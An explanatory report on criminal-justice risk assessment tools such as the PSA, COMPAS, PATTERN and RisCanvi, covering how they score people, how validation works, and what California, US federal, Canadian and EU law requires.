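# Governing risk assessment tools in criminal justice: validation, disclosure and the effects of repeated use

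## What risk assessment tools do and where they are used

A risk assessment tool is a fixed procedure that uses facts about a person to estimate how likely a future event is, such as a missed court date or a new arrest. The facts come from criminal records and, for many tools, an interview. The output is a score, usually on a short scale or in bands such as low, medium and high. A judge, prison official or parole board then makes the decision and may consider the score along with anything else the law allows.

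Before risk assessment tools existed, psychologists, social workers and probation officers relied on their own judgement of who would offend again. The CSG Justice Center (2020), a US policy organisation, dates the first structured tools to the 1970s and cites evidence that unstructured assessments are not particularly accurate. Nearly every US state and the federal government have since adopted a tool in some form, according to *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from the criminal justice news outlet The Appeal.

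### The stages of a case

A person can be assessed with several tools in a single case. The first is usually a pretrial tool, used within a day or two of arrest, when a judge decides whether the person will wait for trial at home or in jail. It estimates the chance that the person will miss a hearing or be arrested again before the case closes. At sentencing, the background report on the defendant may include a risk score. Prison staff use scores to decide a prisoner's security level and programmes, a process called classification. Probation and parole officers use them to decide how closely to supervise someone in the community.

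Parole boards consult risk scores when considering early release. Pennsylvania's board began using machine-learning forecasts in 2013 and stopped in late 2019, after the state's corrections department raised concerns about racial bias. The tool's designer, Richard Berk, rejects that interpretation of the data, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Who Is Most Likely to Commit Another Crime?*

The outcome a tool needs to predict depends on the stage of the criminal justice process. Whether someone will appear in court is important at a bail hearing but irrelevant to a parole board. Agencies sometimes use a tool at a stage it was not designed for. COMPAS, one of the best-known tools, began as case-management software for corrections departments, and courts later adopted it for sentencing.

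### Six tools in outline

Risk assessment tools come in two forms. A points table gives each answer a whole number of points, and the total determines the score. A statistical model multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. In logistic regression, a common method, a sum *s* becomes the probability 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Developers often use statistical analysis to set the points in a points table too. The practical difference is that a defence lawyer can check a published points table by hand.

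- The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points table for bail decisions. The US philanthropy Arnold Ventures built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*.
- LSI-R, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, is a points table of 54 items on matters such as work, family and drug use. Probation or prison staff fill it in after an interview.
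- PATTERN is the points table of the US federal prisons, which Congress required in the First Step Act of 2018. Its points come from statistical models, as the National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) explains.
- COMPAS is a commercial statistical model from the company Northpointe, now called equivant. It belongs to a software suite with modules for pretrial services, jail, probation, prison and parole, which equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) describes.
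- OASys is the Offender Assessment System of the prison and probation services in England and Wales. Staff complete a long structured assessment, and statistical models turn parts of it into risk scores.
- RisCanvi is a logistic regression model that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It sorts prisoners into low, medium and high risk, and staff draw on the result for parole requests, changes to the conditions of a sentence and rehabilitation plans.

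A tool can be used on a much broader population than the one it was built on. Northpointe built the pretrial scale of COMPAS from data on 2,831 felony defendants in a single Michigan county, according to a Stanford Law School factsheet (2019).

### Static and dynamic inputs

Static inputs are facts a person cannot change, such as past convictions or age at first arrest. Dynamic inputs, such as employment, education and progress in treatment, can change. RisCanvi uses 20 static and 23 dynamic inputs (Singh and Castillo, 2026, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*). COMPAS also combines the two, according to Northpointe (2011). The PSA uses only age, the current charge and the court record. Its final version leaves out housing, employment and health, according to a second factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019).

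A tool that uses only records takes less staff time than one that requires interviews. Multnomah County in Oregon, which includes Portland, switched to the PSA in June 2023 because the interviews for its previous tool limited how many people staff could assess, according to *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026). But people cannot lower their PSA scores by finding a job or finishing treatment. Their scores fall only with time, and only a little. For example, a single missed hearing adds two points to the court-attendance total for two years and one point after that.

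Dynamic inputs do not guarantee that a prisoner's risk score will fall as they respond to rehabilitation, although a RisCanvi score should in principle do so. When Singh and Castillo built alternative models from Catalan data, they added explicit constraints to ensure that scores would fall with rehabilitation.

### Scoring one defendant

Police have arrested Daniel Price, a fictional 26-year-old, for a nonviolent theft. He has one earlier conviction, a misdemeanor for which he paid a fine. Fourteen months ago he missed a hearing in that case, and the court issued a warrant. He has no other charge pending and has never received a jail sentence. The table applies the points in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports the jurisdictions that use the PSA. A dash marks a factor that does not count towards a given outcome.

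| Factor | Daniel | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 26 | – | 0 | – |
| Current charge violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior conviction (misdemeanor) | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearing, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
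| Missed hearing, longer ago | None | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | None | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | | 3 of 7 | 2 of 13 | 1 of 7 |
| Score | | 4 (scale 1–6) | 2 (scale 1–6) | No flag |

The missed hearing accounts for two of Daniel's three points for court attendance. Under the organisation's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff count a missed hearing whatever the reason, unless the person was in custody, even if the court later dismissed the case. Daniel's would therefore have counted even if he had been in hospital that day. The judge can be told the reason, but it does not change the score.

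A jurisdiction needs a decision framework, a set of local rules, to turn the scores into a recommendation. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) has twelve steps. Staff complete the PSA first and then check the charge. For murder and certain firearms offences, the recommendation is against release, whatever the scores. For other defendants, a 6 on either scale normally leads to the same recommendation. For the rest, staff look up the two scores in a grid with court attendance on one side and new arrests on the other. Daniel's scores of 4 and 2 correspond to the lowest level of monitoring, which is one phone call a month in addition to the automatic court reminders and record checks that every released defendant gets.

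A change in the framework can matter more than a change in the tool. In June 2022 New Jersey's legislature required a recommendation against release for specific gun charges, and New Jersey Courts (2022) revised the framework to match without changing the PSA's points. Frameworks also differ from place to place. Judges in Multnomah County use the PSA only to set the intensity of monitoring, not to choose between release and jail. This is closer to what the developer intended, because the *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research leaves detention out of the grid.

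The judge then decides, and may override the recommendation. Daniel's judge would do so by ordering fortnightly meetings in person, or no monitoring at all. In New Jersey, the prosecution and the defence can both argue that the scores misrepresent the person, according to the website Mapping Pretrial Injustice. In Santa Cruz County, California, judges followed 84% of recommendations to detain but only 47% of recommendations to release, according to Human Rights Watch figures cited by The Appeal.

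### What the numbers mean

A defendant's risk scores mean little without data on what happened to earlier defendants with the same scores. Severson and colleagues counted these outcomes for 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico. They found that 63.3% of people with a 4 for court attendance came to court, and 87.8% of those with a 2 for new arrests had no new arrest or charge.

Those percentages depend on what the researchers counted. Recidivism means offending again, but officials don't learn of every offence, so they count rearrests, reconvictions or returns to prison within a set period. If police rearrest 50 of 100 released people, courts convict 35 and 25 go back to prison, the recidivism rate is 50%, 35% or 25%, depending on the measure. The makers of COMPAS use rearrest within two years. Arrest data are plentiful, but they reflect where police patrol as well as who offends, and they include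 people who did nothing wrong. RisCanvi's developers count only people who enter prison on a new sentence within five years of release. That measure is slower, and it takes legal work to identify people who went back to prison for a crime they committed before their first term.

The base rate is the share of the whole group to whom the event happens. In New Mexico, the base rate for missing court was about 24%. About 37% of Daniel's group missed court, but about 12% had a new arrest, compared with a base rate of 20%. A single overall label would have hidden this difference, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) forbids agencies to combine the PSA's scores into one.

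A risk assessment tool is well calibrated if its predicted rates match the observed rates. For example, if it gives 100 people a 40% risk of reoffending, about 40 of them reoffend. The PSA doesn't give individuals a percentage, so researchers check whether the observed rate rises with each score. It generally does, but the same score can correspond to different rates in different places. Among people with the highest risk score for missing court, 43% missed court in Multnomah County and 51.5% did in New Mexico.

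The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. Lovins and Magnuson found an AUC of 0.633 for missed court appearances in Multnomah County. This means that if a random person who missed court is paired with a random person who did not, the one who missed court will have the higher score about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. According to Lovins and Magnuson, most criminal justice tools fall between 0.60 and 0.70, though PATTERN reaches 0.75 to 0.79. In New Mexico, the PSA had an AUC of 0.713 for missed court appearances but only 0.584 for its violence flag. The AUC depends only on the order in which a tool ranks people, so doubling everyone's estimated risk would leave it unchanged, even though the tool would no longer be calibrated.

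The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend, or did not miss court, whom the tool had called high risk. New Mexico's figures imply that about 8,200 people came to court as required and that about 850 of them had scored 5 or 6. A court that treated those scores as high risk would have a false positive rate of about 10%. Lowering the threshold to 4 would roughly double the rate. Where to set the threshold is a policy choice. The dispute over COMPAS and race arose because one side compared false positive rates and the other compared how often people with the same score were rearrested.

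### Who is responsible for what

The developer chooses the inputs and weights and may set conditions of use. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, for instance, requires agencies to score the PSA by computer rather than by hand. The agency, often a probation department or pretrial service, gathers the records and runs the tool. In Multnomah County, officers based in the jail fill in the nine factors from state and local databases. Local officials, ideally with defence lawyers and prosecutors, write the decision framework. The court decides the individual case. The Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2023) sets out the council's duty to publish how often judges in the counties of its pretrial pilot programme depart from the recommendation.

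A validator measures how accurately the tool predicts and whether it does so equally well for different groups. For PATTERN, the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, hires outside consultants to do this each year. Lovins and Magnuson test only whether PSA scores match outcomes, and leave to separate studies whether the monitoring that followed helped or harmed anyone. An auditor checks the tool in use more broadly, which may include its data, its legal basis, the decisions people make with it and the results. External audits of RisCanvi found that it missed many people who went on to reoffend, and that its false positive rates differed significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners.

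### The next score

Most people who are scored once will be scored again. Catalan prisons are supposed to repeat the RisCanvi assessment every six months, although Singh and Castillo found longer gaps for most prisoners. US pretrial staff complete a new PSA when police arrest someone on a warrant for a missed hearing, even without a new charge. By then the earlier decision is part of the person's record. Under the PSA, a jail sentence of 14 days or more counts against a person even if he already served it while awaiting trial. If a judge overrode the recommendation for Daniel, kept him in jail for a month and later sentenced him to time served, that sentence would add two points to his next total for new arrests.

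## What the law requires an agency to test, and how often

Many laws and court rules require agencies to use a "validated" risk assessment tool without defining the word. Those that define it generally refer to a test of predictive accuracy, overall and for different groups.

The rules differ on who must test a tool and what happens after a bad result. In 2019, California passed Senate Bill 36 (SB 36), a detailed law on pretrial tools. The First Step Act of 2018 governs PATTERN, the risk assessment tool used in US federal prisons, and New York's 2019 bail law sets conditions for pretrial tools there. In Canada, the duty comes from a general statute on prisoners' information, which the Supreme Court applied to risk assessment tools in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates tools that count as AI systems, though most of its requirements for them have not yet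 taken effect.

| | California | US federal prisons | New York | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test | The pretrial services agency | The Attorney General | The law names no one | The federal prison service | The provider, which may be a public authority |
| What the test covers | Accuracy; disparate effect by gender, race or ethnicity | Statistical validity; disparities within a risk category; use of dynamic inputs | Predictive accuracy; discrimination | Accuracy for Indigenous prisoners | Accuracy; bias in the data |
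| Whose data | The agency's own, or a similar Californian area's | No rule | No rule | No rule | Data that represent the people and setting |
| How often | At least every three years | Every year | "Regularly" | When there is reason for doubt | Before release, then continuing monitoring |
| Who checks | The Judicial Council lists agencies that comply | Congress's audit agency, every two years | Anyone who requests the studies | A court, if a prisoner sues | The provider itself, then a national authority |
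| After a bad result | No set consequence | The Attorney General revises the tool | The tool no longer meets the conditions for use | More research, and possibly an end to use | Correction or withdrawal; penalties |

### California's SB 36

SB 36 covers every local public agency that chooses to score people awaiting trial and pass the results to a court. To "validate" a tool, the agency must use scientifically accepted methods to measure how accurately and reliably the tool assesses the risk that a released person will miss court or commit a new offence before the case ends. The agency must also measure any disparate effect or bias by gender, race or ethnicity.

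The agency must validate its risk assessment tool at least once every three years, using the most recent data from its own area. If it has none, it may use data from a similar area in California. The multi-jurisdiction dataset used to develop the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) would not satisfy this rule.

The statute requires agencies to measure a tool's performance but sets no minimum standard. An agency could find that its tool had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, publish the study and keep using the tool without breaching SB 36. A stricter early draft on LegiScan, a website that tracks US bills, counted a tool as validated only if scientific methods had shown that it predicted accurately and minimised disparate impact. That draft also listed age, economic circumstances and disability alongside race and gender. The maximum interval between validations was six months until an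 amendment raised it to three years. A later amendment, also on LegiScan, replaced the duty to minimise disparate impact with a duty to measure it, and cut the list to gender, race and ethnicity.

SB 36 sets no penalty for an agency that misses the deadline. The Judicial Council leaves such an agency off its list of agencies that have met the validation and publication duties.

The three-year duty is still in force, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page, which also provides validation studies of four tools, including the PSA. The page gives the first deadline as 1 July 2021, six months later than the date in the 2019 text. The duty matters statewide because all 58 trial courts use pretrial tools, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026).

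The Judicial Council must also publish a yearly report. For each tool, the report gives the predictive accuracy by gender, race or ethnicity, and offence type, and the share of cases in which a judge's decision to release or detain differed from the recommendation. It also reports how many people judges release, how many of them come to court at each risk level, and how many people at each level of supervision miss court or face a new arrest. This duty is narrower than the duty to validate because it applies only to agencies that assess people under a contract with the courts, and for some of them it depends on funding.

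SB 36 requires a single proportion for how often judges depart from each tool's recommendations, with no breakdown by race or by the direction of the departure. That figure can mislead because it would hide a pattern like the one in Santa Cruz County, where judges rejected recommendations to release far more often than recommendations to detain.

SB 36 also required recommendations by July 2022 on how to reduce bias in pretrial decisions. The Judicial Council of California published them in January 2023 as *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing*.

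### The First Step Act and state rules elsewhere

The First Step Act requires the Attorney General to review and validate PATTERN, the risk assessment tool used in federal prisons, every year and to publish the review. The review must include a statistical validation and a check that scores reflect dynamic inputs, which are factors that can change during imprisonment. It must also compare recidivism rates among prisoners in the same risk category to find unwarranted disparities between demographic groups.

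That comparison tests calibration by group. It would not reveal a gap in false positive rates, which can exist even when people with the same label reoffend at the same rate across groups.

The Act is more specific than SB 36 about what must follow a review. The Attorney General must make whatever revisions the review calls for, including changes to reduce disparities as far as possible. The weakness is that the Attorney General also heads the department that runs the prisons. As an outside check, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, must audit the use of the assessment system every two years.

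The Act also requires prisoners in rehabilitation programmes to have their risk reassessed at least once a year, and more often if they are at medium or high risk and have less than five years left before release. The result affects whether prisoners can use credits from those programmes to move early to home confinement or supervised release.

New York's law requires a test and sets a standard for the result. Courts there may consider a tool that predicts whether a defendant will return to court, but may not base release on predicted dangerousness. The tool must not discriminate by race, sex or other protected characteristics, and it must be revalidated regularly. The law does not specify how often to revalidate it or how to measure discrimination, which could lead to a dispute like the one over COMPAS.

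Some states control which tools courts may use. In December 2018 Missouri's Supreme Court told judges to consider the results of a validated tool if one was available and the court had approved it. Arizona's pretrial services must use a tool that the state's judicial council has approved. Approval stops a county from adopting an untested product, but it doesn't show that the tool still predicts well ten years later.

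### Ewert v. Canada

Canada's rule covers prisoner information in general and was not written for risk assessment tools. Section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act requires the federal prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, argued that the service had broken this duty. It had used five psychological and statistical tools on Indigenous prisoners without establishing that the tools worked for them.

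The Supreme Court held that a score is information about a prisoner, so the prison service must take reasonable steps to ensure that the score is accurate. It rejected the service's argument that the duty covered basic facts about a prisoner but not assessments drawn from them. The service had known of doubts about the tools since 2000 and had kept using them without doing the research that could resolve those doubts.

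The Court declared that the service had breached its duty by failing to check whether the tools were accurate for Indigenous prisoners. It did not find that they were inaccurate, and Ewert lost his constitutional claims, which needed proof of what the tools did. The Court explained that the service must at least research whether the tools' accuracy varied between cultures, and that depending on the results, it might have to stop using them for Indigenous prisoners.

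Canada's duty arises when there is credible doubt about a tool, whereas California's SB 36 requires validation on a fixed schedule. An agency that validates its tool every three years by gender and race, while ignoring good evidence that it fails for people with a learning disability, would comply with SB 36 but would probably breach a rule like Canada's. The drawback of Canada's rule is that enforcing it depended on one prisoner taking his case to the country's highest court.

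### Which tools the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act bans some forms of crime prediction and permits others subject to its duties for "high-risk" systems. The ban, in Article 5(1)(d), has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their behaviour.

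The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Without this exception, it would seem to cover every reoffending tool. The European Commission interprets the exception broadly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In the draft's examples, a conviction or a detention on suspicion provides the necessary facts, so prisons, probation services and courts may use reoffending tools. A defence lawyer could object that a conviction is evidence of a past crime, while the tool predicts a future one. The guidelines are a consultation draft, and the courts have final authority over how the law is interpreted.

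Tools that the EU AI Act does not ban usually fall under its Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. Point 6(d) covers tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes the execution of criminal penalties, so the point also covers tools used in prisons and probation. The Commission's draft puts tools used in criminal courts under the same point.

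A tool stays in this class even if a human makes every decision. The Act exempts systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. Software that checks a probation officer's form for empty fields would be exempt, but a tool that produces a risk score would not.

The draft is less clear about tools that rely only on a criminal record. One paragraph excludes any assessment based solely on past criminal behaviour from point 6(d), but the annex itself could equally mean that assessing past criminal behaviour is one of the listed uses.

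These rules apply only to an "AI system", which the Act defines as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. Such a system "may" adapt after release but does not have to, so a model with fixed weights can qualify. A points table that an officer adds up on paper is not machine-based, so the Act does not cover it.

It is less clear whether the Act covers the same table in software. A program that adds up nine numbers follows fixed rules, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. But developers often derive the points from data by statistical methods, and the preamble treats learning from data as a form of inference. Even logistic regression, the method behind RisCanvi, may fall outside the Act, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition, in a passage on optimisation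 methods, exclude some uses of it as basic data processing. The 2026 draft does not settle the matter, because its examples assume that the tool is an AI system.

This uncertainty could let an agency avoid the Act's duties by converting a statistical model into a paper points table that produces almost the same scores and decisions. An agency would be safer treating any computerised tool with data-derived weights as covered, since the consequences for the people it scores are the same either way.

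### Data, accuracy and monitoring under the AI Act

Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops or commissions a tool and puts it into service under its own name. A justice ministry that commissions its own tool can therefore be both the provider and the "deployer", the Act's term for the user. A reoffending tool does not need outside certification before use. Within Annex III, certification bodies currently deal only with biometric systems, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act.

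Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the datasets used to build and test a tool to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as complete and free of errors as possible. They must also take account of the place and setting in which the tool will operate. This resembles California's preference for local data, but it does not oblige the provider to use the agency's own records. For tools built without training a model on data, these rules apply only to the test data.

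Providers must also examine the data for biases that could violate fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They must take steps to detect, prevent and reduce any bias they find.

Checking for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which EU law specially protects. Article 4a, added in 2026, lets providers process such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data would not suffice, then restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. Deployers may do the same but are not required to. In California, by contrast, an agency cannot complete a validation without data on race or ethnicity.

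Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a tool's life, without giving a number. The provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Providers must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, but only in systems that "continue to learn" after release.

That clause does not cover tools with fixed weights, but they can still produce feedback effects. A high score on the PSA, for example, can lead to a jail stay that adds points to the defendant's next score.

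Tools that developers refit every few years are a borderline case. Each new version learns from records that earlier scores influenced, but it does so during development, not while in use. A refit probably counts as a change of design, so Article 10 would apply but the feedback clause would not.

The wording on outputs and inputs in Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies whether or not a system keeps learning. The concern, according to *Recital 67* in the Act's preamble, is that biases can gradually increase and so amplify existing discrimination. But Article 10 requires providers to examine datasets, and they can do so without tracking individual prisoners from one assessment to the next.

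Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor a tool after release. Under a recital, this monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities. The Act defines such data as information whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings, so ordinary records of release and reconviction should remain available. Providers must also report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights law, but a harm that builds up over several assessments may never produce an event that anyone recognises as an incident. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027 and could use it to address such harms.

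### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A provider that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

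If a tool enters service before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly after that date. However, tools intended for public authorities must meet them by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if their design hasn't changed.

If RisCanvi counts as an AI system, Catalonia has until August 2030 to meet the duties, because the tool is already in use. If Catalonia significantly redesigns it before then, for example in 2028, the duties apply from the date of the redesign. Agencies therefore have a reason to postpone improving old tools.

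### The effect of using a tool

All these regimes provide for testing a tool's predictions, but none clearly requires an agency to measure whether using the tool changes how many people go to jail, miss court or reoffend.

California's yearly report comes closest to measuring the effects of supervision, because it shows outcomes at each level. But suppose 30% of people under strict supervision miss court, compared with 10% of those under light supervision. Strict supervision might be doing harm. Or, since agencies assign it to people with high scores, it might be helping people who would otherwise have missed court even more often. The report cannot distinguish between these explanations. The California Legislature declared an intent to reduce bias resulting from the use of pretrial tools, but the duty to validate covers only bias in the tool itself.

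The First Step Act requires research into which prison programmes reduce recidivism, but this research need not cover what happens to prisoners who stay in prison longer because of a high PATTERN score. In Canada, section 24(1) concerns the accuracy of information. It does not require the prison service to check whether a prediction was accurate partly because the decision it led to made reoffending more likely.

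In the EU, public authorities must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe whom the system will affect and what harm it could do. They must update this forecast if circumstances change, but they do not have to compare it with what later happened to people.

None of these laws expressly requires an agency to link one person's successive assessments, which is the only way to see whether an early score affected a later one. The records needed to do this may already exist in California, where SB 36 lets the Judicial Council share individual-level data with outside researchers if a contract protects people's privacy.

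## How to carry out a validation study and read its results

The studies these laws require all follow the same plan. A validator takes people from past cases, looks up their scores and counts how many later missed court or reoffended. The validator must decide whom to include, what to count as a failure, how long to follow each person and which groups to compare. Each choice can change the result, so a careful validator writes them down before looking at any outcomes.

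### Choosing the people and their scores

The cohort, meaning the people in the study, should resemble those the agency will score next. That favours recent cases from the agency's own area, but local cohorts shrink quickly as ineligible cases are removed. Yolo County in California uses the Ohio Risk Assessment System's pretrial tool, a points table with seven items. RDA Consulting's *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Study* (2024) began with 1,863 people whom the county had assessed between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 1,760 had a release decision within 180 days of the assessment, and 1,622 had one early enough to allow three months of follow-up. Judges had released only 729 of them, who became the cohort.

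A statewide study can also exclude most of its original sample. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021) started with 134,253 assessed bookings and kept 23,353. It left out people who stayed in jail and people whose cases were still open. The data covered about 15 months for most counties, so slow cases were the most likely to be excluded. Los Angeles supplied about 89% of the cases scored with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), so the California results for that tool mostly describe one county.

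When a person has several scores, the validator has to choose which to test. RDA Consulting used each person's earliest assessment, which gave the longest follow-up. For PATTERN, the federal prison tool, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested both the first and the last score. The last score predicted men's reoffending better, with an AUC of 0.775 against 0.739 for the first. An agency that uses scores to plan a prisoner's first year should look at the AUC for the first score.

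Ideally, a validation study tests the scores that staff actually gave. The PATTERN study instead calculated scores from the records of 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. One advantage is that decisions based on PATTERN could hardly have affected the outcomes, since most of these people left before the Justice Department published the tool. But this method cannot reveal mistakes that staff make in scoring, and the study's version of the tool can differ from the one staff use. For example, the study counted prisoners on a waiting list for classes as not enrolled, while the Bureau of Prisons counts them as participants.

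PATTERN also shows why a validator should check the arithmetic first. Independent consultants who examined the tool's data and code found several errors in scoring, coding and specification, according to the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs. The National Institute of Justice published the errors in January 2021. The Bureau of Prisons then corrected the typos on its scoring forms, but the Justice Department put off recalculating the points from corrected data. The recalculated version, PATTERN 1.3, was not used until April 2022.

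A tool is reliable if two officers would give the same person the same score. RDA Consulting asked nine Yolo County officers about this, and all were confident that a colleague would reach the same result. Only three said they always consult the scoring guide, although supervisors review the scores. The officers' confidence is weak evidence of agreement, so a better test would be to have two officers independently score the same 50 people and then count the differences.

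### Choosing the outcome and the follow-up period

The Judicial Council measured new offences by arrests, violent arrests, charges and convictions. Depending on the tool, police rearrested 32% to 38% of released people before their case ended, including 9% to 11% for a violent offence. Prosecutors filed new charges against 12% to 18%, and courts convicted 9% to 12%. The true gap between arrests and convictions is probably smaller, because California's courts do not report all charges and convictions to the state and some cases were unfinished.

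Rearrest data arrive quickly, and the large number of events makes estimates more precise. But the data also reflect how police behave. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, rearrest data exaggerate the difference in offending. They also make a tool look fairer than it is, because the extra arrests seem to confirm the high scores.

Counting convictions instead of arrests excludes some unfounded arrests, but convictions take longer to appear and reflect the choices of prosecutors and courts. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a reconviction measure for PATTERN. More than two years later, GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Federal Prisons* (2026) that it was still too soon to say whether the data would be usable.

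Where data on both new arrests and new convictions exist, a validator can run the study once with each. In California, Black people with middle or high PSA scores had fewer new arrests than white people with the same scores. For convictions, the difference was mostly within the margin of error. An agency that reported only one of these results would give a misleading picture.

Some studies combine several outcomes into one measure. RDA Consulting's main measure, "any pretrial failure", covers missed hearings, new offences and revocations, in which someone loses their release for breaking its conditions. People under supervision have more conditions to break, so if judges order supervision mainly for people with high scores, revocations will rise with the score partly because of those orders. RDA Consulting also reported each outcome separately, so readers can check for this effect.

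A validation study of a pretrial tool can follow people until their cases end or for a fixed time. Following them until the case ends matches the legal question, but it gives people with slow cases more time to fail. The Judicial Council therefore adjusted some of its statistics for days spent on release. RDA Consulting followed everyone for three months, the average length of release in its cohort, so it missed later failures.

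Prison tools need a longer follow-up period. In the PATTERN cohort, 28.5% of men had reoffended within one year and 46.8% within three. RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, uses a five-year period. A longer period captures more reoffending, but with five years of follow-up, even the newest results describe people who left prison at least five years ago.

### Measuring ranking and calibration

The Judicial Council judged how well each tool ranks people using a common scale that calls an AUC below 0.55 poor, 0.55 to 0.63 fair, 0.64 to 0.70 good and anything higher excellent. These labels are generous, because a "good" tool with an AUC of 0.64 wrongly orders about 36% of pairs in which one person had the predicted outcome and the other did not.

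On this scale, the PSA in California was excellent for new arrests, good for missed hearings and fair for violent arrests. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) reports values from 0.55 to 0.68 across several local studies. The largest study it describes covered over 168,000 cases in Kentucky, and all three PSA scales exceeded 0.64. Yolo County's tool reached 0.72 for any pretrial failure. PATTERN's four scales, which cover general and violent reoffending for men and women, ranged from 0.745 to 0.776 for the last score.

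The study should also report the observed failure rate at each score or risk level. In Yolo County, 9% of low-risk, 23% of moderate-risk and 48% of high-risk people failed within three months, so more than half of the high-risk group did not fail. Among men leaving federal prison, the three-year failure rates for PATTERN's four risk levels were 10%, 31%, 59% and 78%.

If a tool gives each person a percentage, the validator can group people by predicted risk, such as 30% to 40%, and check whether each group's observed rate falls within its range.

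Accuracy, the share of predictions that were correct, can be misleading. According to Singh and Castillo, RisCanvi's predictions were correct for 71.5% of the people who left Catalan prisons in 2019. But only 29% of those people reoffended, so a tool that predicted that no one would reoffend would have been correct for 71% of them. RisCanvi missed 84% of the people who did reoffend.

The Judicial Council of California's yearly report, published in December 2024, uses "predictive accuracy" in a different sense, to mean the share of people at each score who came to court or avoided new charges. Those rates are useful, but they are not a full validation, and the report refers readers to separate validation studies for that.

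### Comparing groups

Suppose a tool rates people in two groups of 1,000 as high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of people rated high risk and 20% of people rated low risk reoffend. The tool rates 750 people in group A as high risk and 250 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk people who reoffend | 450 of 750 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 50 of 250 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
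| Base rate | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| False positive rate | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The tool is equally well calibrated for both groups and ranks people about equally well in each. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be rated high risk as those in group B.

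ProPublica, a US news organisation, and Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, argued over a gap of this kind, and both cited correct figures. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) compared COMPAS scores with rearrests over two years in Broward County, Florida. Among people who were not rearrested, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants but 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe replied that a medium or high score meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with such a score were rearrested.

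The two measures are linked by a formula, which Alexandra Chouldechova set out in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let *p* be the base rate, *v* the share of high-risk people who reoffend and *c* the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk. Then:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

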